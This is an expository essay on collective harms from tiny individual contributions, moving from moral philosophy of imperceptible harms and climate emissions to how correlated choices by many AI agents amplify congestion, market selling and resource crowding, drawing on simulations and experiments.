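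Suppose a restaurant closes its online booking page after 1,000 no-shows, and the closure does 1,000 units of harm to other diners. A diner who doesn't turn up, and has no idea how many others have done the same, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the closure. The expected harm is 1/1,000 × 1,000, or 1 unit. If staying at home is worth less than 1 unit to the diner, the diner should turn up or cancel, even though there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that not turning up wouldn't trigger the closure.

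Kagan's example is a butcher who orders more chickens only after selling a certain number. If the number is 25, each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds, so on average each purchase adds one bird to the butcher's orders. The expected harm is the same for any batch size, because a larger batch makes the chance smaller and the order larger in the same proportion.

Parfit had already applied this reasoning to voting. He estimated that one vote in a large state that could go either way had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Because the result would affect 200 million Americans, the expected total benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate won. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half the burden of voting.

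The weak point is the probability of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 25. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) challenges it with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in a basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If sales ever passed 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is one extra shirt printed.

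But the buyer makes a difference only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt that month, and sales never come close. Suppose sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which is generous given Richard's record. The chance of making a difference is then about one in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is less than a ten-millionth of an extra shirt. Budolfson thinks meat supply chains are more like Richard's basement than Kagan's butcher, because they have enough waste and slack to absorb one customer's decision.

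The objection is sound, and it also works in the other direction. If Richard had sold 17,990 shirts by the last afternoon of the month, one more purchase would have a far greater than 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching the trigger. Similarly, one more request to the server described earlier does far more harm when the server is near capacity than at a quiet time. Kagan's figure is right when people have no idea how close they are to the trigger, or when harm rises in proportion to use. Otherwise the expected harm of one act may be far below or far above the average. Researchers might be able to tell which from a booking company's traffic logs, but not from moral argument alone.

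### Harms with no trigger

Some harms, such as the pain of the torturers' victims, seem to build up without any trigger. Unlike Parfit, Kagan finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without the victim feeling any difference, and argues that these cases contain hidden triggers. If the victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with 1,000 switches on, the report must change somewhere in between, and the switch that changes it makes a real difference.

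Julia Nefsky disputed this in a reply published the same year. The victim's report may change at the 400th switch on one run and at the 430th on another because there is no exact point at which discomfort becomes pain. Spiekermann compares this to a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange so gradually that no two neighbours look different, although the ends clearly do. If pain works like this, no switch has any chance of making a morally relevant difference, so the expected harm of flipping one is zero, however many victims there are.

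Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, suggests that gentrification may be a real case. No single affluent newcomer drives out the poorer residents of a neighbourhood, and the harm doesn't begin at any particular number of newcomers.

Much of what agents do to bystanders looks easier than this, because people can measure it in seconds, pounds or kilograms. Nefsky's objection can still apply to some of it. If a delay is bad only because people mind it, a delay of three milliseconds may not be bad at all, and then many such delays would add up to no harm.

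### How much harm one person's emissions do

Kagan's approach fits carbon dioxide better than chickens or T-shirts. A store's inventory can absorb a small change in demand for those goods, whereas the warming from one person's emissions is very nearly proportional to the amount emitted. Several philosophers have therefore tried to quantify the harm.

John Nolt's *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011) estimates the harm caused by one person's emissions. Nolt divided the country's emissions, including those of industry and government, equally among Americans, and took one person's lifetime share to be about one two-billionth of the relevant world total. Nolt then supposed that climate change would kill or seriously harm four billion people over the next thousand years. On these assumptions, each American's share of the harm is two people killed or seriously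 harmed.

Nolt presented this as a crude estimate. Nobody knows whether the number of victims will be four billion, and the estimate counts a death and a serious injury equally. It also assumes that each tonne does the average amount of damage. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, objects that a similar calculation, which multiplies an act's share of total emissions by the total harm, isn't a calculation of expected harm because it leaves out the probabilities.

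Parfit showed that dividing a group's total effect equally among its members can misstate the difference each one makes. If four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners and a fifth joins them, each can claim to have saved 20. But the fifth person added nothing, and might have saved ten people somewhere else. The error is probably smaller with carbon dioxide, because an extra tonne does add to the warming.

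John Broome reached a much lower figure in *Climate Matters* (2012). Spiekermann quotes the estimate that a typical person's lifetime emissions in a rich country "wipe out more than six months of a healthy human life". Suppose that a person emits 20 tonnes a year for 80 years, and that Nolt's two victims each lose 40 years of life, or 80 years in total. Each kilogram then shortens somebody's life by about 26 minutes, and a 25-mile drive that emits 14 kilograms shortens it by about six hours. If we use Broome's six months instead of Nolt's 80 years, the same drive takes away a little over two minutes.

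In *Against Denialism* (2019), Broome later defended the underlying reasoning against philosophers who hold that one person's emissions do no harm. The weather is so unstable that even a short drive will eventually change which storms form and where they strike. Some of those changes will hurt people and others will spare them, and nobody can trace any of them to the driver. But the drive also makes the world very slightly warmer, and a warmer world is on balance more dangerous. The drive therefore certainly causes expected harm, even though its actual harm is uncertain, and Broome thinks expected harm should guide decisions.

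In a separate paper on emissions, Budolfson argues against Broome that nobody has to make a sacrifice they know is futile. The principle is hard to fault, so the dispute is over whether cutting one's emissions is futile. A binding cap on emissions could make it futile, for the reasons given earlier. Without a cap, it is hard to see what would cancel out the reduction.

The gap between six hours and two minutes matters more than either figure. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues that the expected-harm approach faces a dilemma. If the expected harm of an ordinary activity is tiny, a modest amount of pleasure outweighs it, and people have no obligation to cut back. If it is large, almost every avoidable journey is wrong, which most people can't believe. Nefsky thinks a better account would require people to do a reasonable amount overall and give them some choice about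 when.

### Taking part and doing one's share

The alternative is to stop looking for a difference that each act makes. In 1984 Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. In the case that seemed to require this view, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but together they killed the victim.

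Four years later, Parfit took the proposal back in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". Individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and a group decides nothing beyond what its members decide. If each gunman expected to kill, each acted wrongly for that reason alone.

The draft also describes a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday, when nobody is at work, and is allowed to use the machines. Lightning has already supplied half the current. It can hardly matter to the victims, or to the morality of pressing the button, whether that half came from lightning or from 500 torturers. Parfit concluded that the nephew acts wrongly because of the small amount of pain he adds, and that a torturer on a working day acts wrongly for the same reason. This brought Parfit close to Glover's position.

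Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they act intending to contribute to its project. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other owes the gardener an apology too. But the 100,000 diners whose agents reload a booking page have no joint project, and neither do drivers. *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (Hormio, 2017) extends the idea to people who belong to no organised group, such as consumers and polluters. They may be complicit in what they cause together, though complicity in this sense doesn't always deserve blame.

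Garrett Cullity argues that a group ought to prevent a serious harm if it can, and that a member who leaves the work to the others is unfairly free-riding. Glover had already rejected a similar argument about elections, pointing out that "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote". By contrast, if someone stops pushing a stalled car, the others must push harder.

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, finds the same gap in all these views. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill. One of them, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old, and his pushing neither moves the car faster nor makes the work easier for anyone else. It would be odd to tell Small that pushing is his fair share of the work, because it does none of the work. If adding a pint to the water cart is equally useless, fairness can't require it. A wish to take part can't require it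 either, because one could express the same support by wearing a T-shirt with a slogan about the thirsty men. Nefsky argues that Kantians and virtue theorists have the same problem, since a generous person, for example, has no reason to make a gift that helps nobody.

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might still fail to happen, and might fail partly because too few people act that way. Adding a pint of water is wasteful once the cart is full, but it helps while the cart is half empty and more water may or may not come, even if no thirsty man will feel better or worse for that pint.

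This matches how people talk about helping, and it sensibly implies that nobody needs to add to a full cart. A sceptic will reply that help which changes nothing isn't really help, and Nefsky's condition gives no way to weigh such help against the burden of giving it. Kahn nevertheless builds on the condition. She argues that people should hold back when a serious harm is close and restraint could help to prevent it, but that their main duty is to create institutions that will prevent it reliably. That main duty is similar to Johnson's, although Johnson thought restraint was pointless until an agreement existed.

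### When one developer sets the rule

All these arguments are about people who each control one small act. The developer of a model that runs 100,000 users' agents can control many such acts at once. Suppose it sets how often each agent may reload a booking page. The server receives 100,000 requests a second if every agent reloads once a second, but only 5,000 if every agent reloads once every 20 seconds. The developer's choice makes a difference of 95,000 requests a second, which anyone watching the server would notice.

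A developer therefore can't use Sinnott-Armstrong's or Johnson's defence. It also doesn't need Kagan's probabilities, since it can predict the total effect quite well without knowing what any one agent will do. Its position resembles that of a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned the switch 1,000 times on one victim. Each turn was imperceptible, but nobody thinks that excuses the person who made all of them.

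The comparison has limits. A developer whose agents send 1% of a site's traffic is one contributor among many, and could make the boat owner's argument about its rivals. Users who dislike a slow agent may switch to a faster one, so the developer would lose customers without reducing the load on the server. And a user who tells an agent to ignore the default has made a separate choice, to which all the earlier arguments apply. But for a rule that covers most of the traffic, the puzzle about unnoticeable differences largely disappears.

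### Should an agent choose for its copies?

More controversially, if thousands of copies of a model face the same decision and will all decide alike, perhaps each copy should reason as if its choice settled what all of them do. An agent reasoning this way would weigh the effect of 100,000 reloads rather than one. Some developers already encourage models, in written guidance, to think of their answers as policies.

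Philosophers test the idea with the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and an exact copy of it act for different users and cannot communicate. Each can either take £10 for its own user or give £100 to the other user. The table shows what the first agent's user receives.

| | The copy gives | The copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives** | £100 | £0 |
| **The agent takes** | £110 | £10 |

Whatever the copy does, the agent's user ends up £10 better off if the agent takes. But two identical agents will presumably do the same thing, so the likely outcomes are £100 each if they give and £10 each if they take. The match doesn't even have to be exact. If *p* is the probability that the copy makes the same choice, then

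**expected value of giving = 100p**

**expected value of taking = 10 + 100(1 − p)**

and giving comes out ahead whenever *p* is above 0.55. This way of calculating treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the copy's, and philosophers call it evidential decision theory.

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation. They hold that a rational agent should count only what its choice causes, and nothing that happens in one room affects the other. A common comparison is a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If smoking itself were harmless, giving it up would be evidence that one lacked the gene, but would not protect one's lungs. In the same way, giving £100 is evidence that the copy gives too, but has no influence on it. Causal decision theorists accept that pairs of givers end up richer than pairs of takers. But they say each giver is richer because its copy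 gave, and would have had £10 more by taking.

In his 1988 draft, Parfit drew a related distinction, though about people rather than copies. Other people's acts are part of the circumstances when one person asks "what should I do?" but not when a group asks "what should we do?" Defenders of the policy view reply that exact copies erase this distinction, because a single reasoning process is running in two places and one copy can't take while the other gives. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this idea into a general rule that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure it shares with its copies. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

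Even if the policy view is right, an agent can apply it badly. The best result on Pigou's two roads has half the drivers on each. A copy that considers only two options, all copies taking the narrow road or all taking the wide one, finds that both take an hour and misses the best policy, which is for each copy to toss a coin. The view also applies only to copies that would choose alike. A copy with a different user's instructions may choose differently, and so may people and rival models. Parfit warned that when we ask "what if everyone did that?", it can be disastrous to ignore what others will in fact do.

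A developer can avoid most of the dispute, because its decision about how to train the copies, made before they exist, causes what they all do later. If the developer wants both users to do well and accepts causal decision theory, it therefore has a causal reason to train the agents to give.

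## Why do AI agents choose alike, and what does that do to the total?

A hundred people who want the same restaurant table will try for it at different times and give up after different numbers of attempts, while a hundred copies of one AI model may all start at midnight and retry at the same interval. Even if both groups send the same number of requests on an average night, the copies are more likely to send theirs at the same time.

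Correlation measures how closely choices move together. It is 0 when they vary independently and 1 when they always match. One cause of correlation is monoculture, where many decisions share one model or a few.

### Sources of similarity

Agents are already close to a monoculture, since Meta's Muse alone sent more than half of the agent requests that HUMAN counted in October. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that two agents on one model can differ only in their context and the software around the model. When those are similar too, the agents tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of possible actions.

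Models from different companies also have much in common because developers train them on overlapping data with similar architectures and techniques. A system that combines several models can therefore still be a monoculture, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a later stage of training, in which developers reward the answers people prefer, may push models toward the same responses, but the paper does not test this explanation.

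Some similarity comes from default settings and public signals rather than from the model. An app's developer may decide that "every morning" means eight o'clock, or that an agent should retry a failed request after one second, and those settings apply to every user who doesn't change them. When an electricity company announces that power gets cheaper at ten, every agent can read the announcement and act on it within seconds. Many people never see it, and the rest respond at different times.

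### Copies of one model

Anthropic reports that agents chose alike in several of its experiments. Thirty agents on one model came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that set no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered every agent's score.

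These are anecdotes about agents with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because their histories will differ and they won't all run on its model, Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

In a controlled comparison, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name, for example, any city, colour or month. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, and two copies of one model did so 58% of the time. When the researchers rewarded participants for answering differently from their partner, agreement fell to 4% among people but only to 27% among copies.

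The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the task. They looked for obscure answers, but copies too often settled on the same one. Making their output more random reduced agreement, but copies still agreed more often than people did. Telling them to list 100 possible answers and then pick one at random worked better, and brought agreement between copies down to 12%. The best policy for identical drivers on Pigou's two roads was for each to toss a coin, and models seem to randomize poorly unless someone tells them how.

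However, the task of naming a city has unusually few constraints. A user who wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday for under £100 gives an agent many more, and other users want other things. The 58% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often two real users' agents would make the same booking.

### Models from different companies

Mixing models helped a good deal in the same experiment. Two different models made the same choice 36% of the time when nothing depended on it, and 8% of the time when they were rewarded for choosing differently. Other tests were less encouraging.

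*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, every question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

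Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had seven models trade a stock in 64 scenarios. They set aside the part of each trade that responded to the stock's true value and compared the rest. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, and having the same developer made no detectable difference. With only 21 pairs, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of sharing a developer.

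*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents each chose among 20 carriers every day. On the first day, up to 76% of the agents running on OpenAI's model asked for the same carrier, which was also the favourite of agents running on Anthropic's and Google's models. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration. A simple formula that scored all carriers the same way also sent most of the work to a few of them, which suggests much of the crowding comes from applying similar criteria to the same list. The favourite carrier later raised its prices, and some agents moved to its rivals.

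A lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared mistakes, because the models' individual error rates also matter. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, and rose slightly by another.

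The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events. Earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro's method inflates the 0.77 because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If one forecaster always said 40% and another always said 60%, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

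### How much agreement is surprising?

Two students who have never met will both get the easy exam questions right and the hard ones wrong, so their results will be correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the same kinds of test results as Kim and colleagues but allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative.

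But the only evidence that a question was hard was that many models got it wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked at OpenAI's models alone, the mistakes those models shared made the questions look hard, so the similarity seemed to disappear. It reappeared when they added other companies' models. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where it is most complete, and these test results can't show whether the models share flaws or the questions are hard.

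Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise a similar doubt about open-ended writing. An earlier study compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which would naturally differ more. Some similarity remained in a fairer comparison, but much of what the earlier study found came from the responses answering the same question. Changing the prompt also reliably produced more varied responses.

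The size of an aggregate externality often doesn't depend on why the agents choose alike. If a million agents fail on a booking page and all retry, the server carries the same load whether the page is confusing or the models share a flaw. The reason does matter for the counterfactual baseline, since a page that confuses every model may confuse people too. It also matters for the remedy, because switching models won't fix a confusing page.

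### The variance of a total

Suppose that *N* agents each make one choice, that each choice has variance σ², and that every pair of choices has correlation ρ. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a fluctuation. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ², so

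**variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

The part that comes from pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, so in a large population it dominates even if ρ is tiny.

Suppose a million agents each decide, at even odds, whether to run a job between 2 and 3 a.m. The expected total is 500,000 jobs, and if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of each choice, σ², is 1/4. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation of the total is 500, so the total is almost always within about 1,000 of 500,000. If the correlation between any two agents' choices, ρ, is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 50,000, and a total of 400,000 or 600,000 would not be unusual.

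Nobody watching two of these agents would notice the link, because they would make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Yet the average of their choices is as unstable as the average of a much smaller independent group:

**effective number of independent agents = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

For the million agents, this comes to about 100. Adding more agents hardly changes it, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

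*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much capital hypothetical AI agents need to cover their losses in all but 1% of cases. An agent working alone needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because one agent's bad luck usually coincides with another's good luck. If all 256 share a base model, their results are no longer independent, and each needs $782.

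A single correlation figure can also fail to show how extreme the worst outcomes are. Suppose the million agents choose independently on 99 nights out of 100, but on the other night a shared fault makes them all choose the same way, with yes and no equally likely. The correlation is again 0.01 and the standard deviation is again about 50,000. But the total is very close to half a million on the 99 nights and either zero or a million on the other.

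Real models show some of this pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations predicted. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed together.

### When a wider spread does more harm

When harm is proportional to the number of jobs run, correlation between agents' choices doesn't change the expected total. If each job emits a gram of carbon dioxide, the million agents emit an average of 500 kilograms a night whether or not their choices are linked. Over a year, nights with low emissions offset those with high emissions.

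When harm is convex, a heavy night adds more harm than a light night removes. Suppose the servers can handle 550,000 jobs in the hour and any jobs beyond that fail. If the agents are independent, that limit is 100 standard deviations above the average, so in practice nothing fails. If their choices have a correlation of 0.01, the limit is only one standard deviation above the average, even though no agent is more demanding than before. If the totals follow a bell curve, the servers then overload about one night in six, and an average of about 4,200 jobs fail per night.

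The size of the effect depends on how sharply harm rises with the total. If harm grew with the square of the total instead of starting at a limit, the same correlation would raise the expected harm by only 1%. Correlation can reduce the expected harm when the damage is all-or-nothing and the average total is already over the limit, because a total that varies widely will sometimes fall below it.

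Electric cars are a physical example. In a field experiment, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, randomly assigned cars to groups of ten, each representing the cars on one local transformer. Cheaper off-peak power moved charging to the cheap hours, but it also created new and larger "shadow peaks" when many cars started charging as the cheap period began. These peaks exceeded local capacity more often. Managing the charging centrally avoided the problem, and drivers tolerated it well.

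Suppose ten cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts during an eight-hour cheap period. If they all start together, the transformer has to supply 70 kilowatts for two hours and nothing for the next six. If the charging is spread evenly over the eight hours, the transformer has to supply only 17.5 kilowatts. Starting together also wastes four times as much energy in the line, because losses rise with the square of the current.

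A shared price was enough to synchronise these cars, without any AI. Household agents that watch prices could widen the effect by bringing in people who would never have bothered to set a timer. They could also reduce it if developers gave each agent a random delay.

When agents choose alike, the total can also stay the same but be concentrated on fewer people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none, although the employers held as many interviews. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out altogether, and they consider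 the objections to monoculture weaker than critics suppose.

### Shared bias

A shared bias shifts the average total, whereas correlation widens the spread around it. If a default setting raises the chance that each of a million agents runs its job at two in the morning from 50% to 60%, the expected total rises from 500,000 to 600,000, even if the agents choose independently. Shared bias is the kind of similarity that matters for harms proportional to the total, such as carbon dioxide emissions. If agents generally ranked flights by price alone, they would favour routes with a stop day after day, and having more agents would not average out the extra emissions.

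This is also why the 58% agreement between copies is not a correlation of 0.58. Agents that always recommend Paris agree every time, but their choices never vary, so hotels in Paris would get large, steady demand. Whether a shared preference counts as bias or correlation depends partly on what people can predict. If every agent unexpectedly starts choosing the same freight carrier, the carrier faces a demand shock, but if it knows in advance, it can buy more trucks.

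Agents that respond to one another can also develop a collective bias that no single agent has. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which random pairs of agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

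For one pair of words, OpenAI's GPT-4o had no real preference when it started with an empty memory. The chance that a group would settle on the word that groups tended to favour nevertheless rose with the size of the group:

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Large groups became predictable, but not from the behavior of a single agent. In another case, Meta's Llama model preferred one word when it acted alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Which word a group settled on could also depend on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with two others, although the individual models had started with almost the same preferences.

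These results come from groups of identical models in a game that rewards agreement. An agent that books a table gets no reward for matching other agents and usually can't see what they choose. The findings are more relevant to agents that negotiate with one another or learn from one another's choices. A test with ten such agents may wrongly predict how ten thousand would behave.

### Feedback and speed

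Agents that never communicate can still affect one another through a price or a queue. Suppose that a price falls by 1% and that agents respond by selling enough to lower it by a further κ%. That fall triggers another of κ²%, and so on. If κ is less than 1, the whole fall is

**1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) per cent**

which is 2% when κ is 0.5 and 20% when κ is 0.95. Correlation raises κ, because more agents sell in response to the same fall. Speed doesn't change this sum, but it determines how much time people have to intervene. If each round of selling takes a day, an exchange can investigate after the first. If each takes a tenth of a second, 50 rounds are over in five seconds.

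The best-known example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official findings reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). One firm had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold many to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

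The 2010 flash crash shows that automatic rules can reinforce one another faster than people can work out what is happening. It was not a case of monoculture, since the large seller and the high-frequency traders were running different programs. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators, stresses that there was no single culprit and that the market had been nervous all day.

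Similar reactions can also steady a market. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices followed a stock's true value more closely as AI models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which said the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. With only AI models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value grew to five to seven times the baseline. Because the commentary told the models what to do, the experiment tests whether they follow the same false guidance as much as whether they judge alike.

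### A model of agent-managed wealth

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), the most detailed study of forced selling by agents, simulates agents that manage clients' savings in 20 large American companies. The companies' underlying returns come from market data for 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents cut a client's holdings when prices become too volatile, and three in ten halve them once the client has lost 15%. Each rule protects the individual client, but when many agents sell at once, they push prices down and volatility up, which triggers more selling.

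Kohli applies the effective-number formula to the agents' opinions about which shares will do well. One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and models from different providers also tend to agree. At that concentration, the opinions of any number of agents vary like those of about two independent investors. Dividing the clients evenly among very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

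Yet concentration among providers did not increase market-wide selling in the simulation. Agents usually sell one share to buy another, so agents with the same opinions move money into the same companies without taking it out of the market. The market falls when agents all reduce their holdings at once, and the risk rules make them do that whichever model they run on.

Kohli measures forced selling by how far agents themselves push the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk every day and traded at once caused a fall 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as a conventional automated adviser did when it held the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month.

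The changes that reduced forced selling were those that made the agents' rules and timing more varied, or limited how much they could trade:

| Change | Effect on forced selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No detectable change |
| More personalised opinions | 3–6% more |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | Up to 12% more |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% less |
| Different risk thresholds for different agents | 52% less |
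| A cap on agents' trading when it surges | 35% less |
| Spread trades, different thresholds and the cap together | 63% less |

The combined changes had no measurable cost to clients. Random noise, by contrast, made agents trade far more often and left clients worse off.

Having several providers helped when only one of them made a mistake. When the dominant provider wrongly read the news as pessimistic, the market fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when one of ten equal providers made the same error. When every provider made the error, the market fell by about the same amount whatever their market shares.

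Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points but did not deepen the slower 2008 and 2022 declines, when they sold early and bought back before the lowest point.

These results come from a simulation because large-scale data on how agents trade do not yet exist. The simulated agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the share of the market they manage is an assumption. The comparison with a conventional adviser uses only three runs per setting and has a wide margin of error. The model also leaves out investors who might anticipate the forced selling and could soften the fall by buying or deepen it by selling first. The benefit of the combined changes is more robust, since they cut forced selling by 59–70% under all 14 alternative assumptions that Kohli tried.

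## What happens in experiments when many agents share a limited resource?

Kohli's simulated agents followed fixed rules. Other researchers have given agents that run on language models a scarce resource to share, and measured how much the group lost. The remedy depends on why the group did badly. The agents may be selfish, so that each gains by taking more at the others' expense. They may be too similar, and crowd into one option although any one of them would do better elsewhere. Or they may fail to coordinate, so that nobody does a job that everybody wants done. To tell these apart, it often helps to calculate how much a single agent would gain by choosing differently while the others carried on as before.

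### Two identical roads

The researchers behind the freight simulation described earlier ran a traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents, each running on a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two roads every day. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the trip on it takes

**travel time = 20 + 80 × n/N minutes**

so everyone spends 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly, and nearly 100 when almost all of them use the same road. Selfish drivers crowd Pigou's narrow road, but these two roads are identical. An even split is the best outcome for the group, and no driver can improve on it by switching, so selfish drivers ought to do well. If *p* is the share of drivers on one of the roads, then

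**average travel time = 60 + 160 × (p − ½)²**

Drivers who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes, because 50 coin tosses rarely split exactly in half.

The researchers changed only the message that the agents received each morning:

| Daily message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
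| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Agents that got no message still knew their own recent travel times. Nearly all of them changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same road day after day, while the road mentioned in the tip was almost empty. When 47 drivers are on one road and three on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95 minutes, and a driver could cut that to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any agent switched, and all ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds.

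The agents all read the same sentence, and each seems to have expected the others to take the recommended road. They all avoided it for that reason, so the expectation was wrong every day. Selfishness cannot explain the loss, since a selfish driver would have switched to the recommended road.

The warning had a similar but smaller effect on agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and no group locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided locking onto one road when the researchers let it reason before answering, and averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even when given only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have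 encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, travel took 71 minutes when every agent received yesterday's travel times, 65 minutes when five received the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. The five warned agents avoided the quieter road, which offset the excess of agents who chose it.

The researchers also had 240 people play the game in 12 groups of 20. The groups averaged 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip and warning. Twenty drivers choosing by coin toss would average the same, but the people had consistent habits. Some usually followed the report and others usually did the opposite, so their differences roughly cancelled out. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Of 100 agents that read the warning, 98 took the recommended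 road on fewer than a tenth of the days.

In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and all of them received the tip and the warning:

| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average | Agents' average | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

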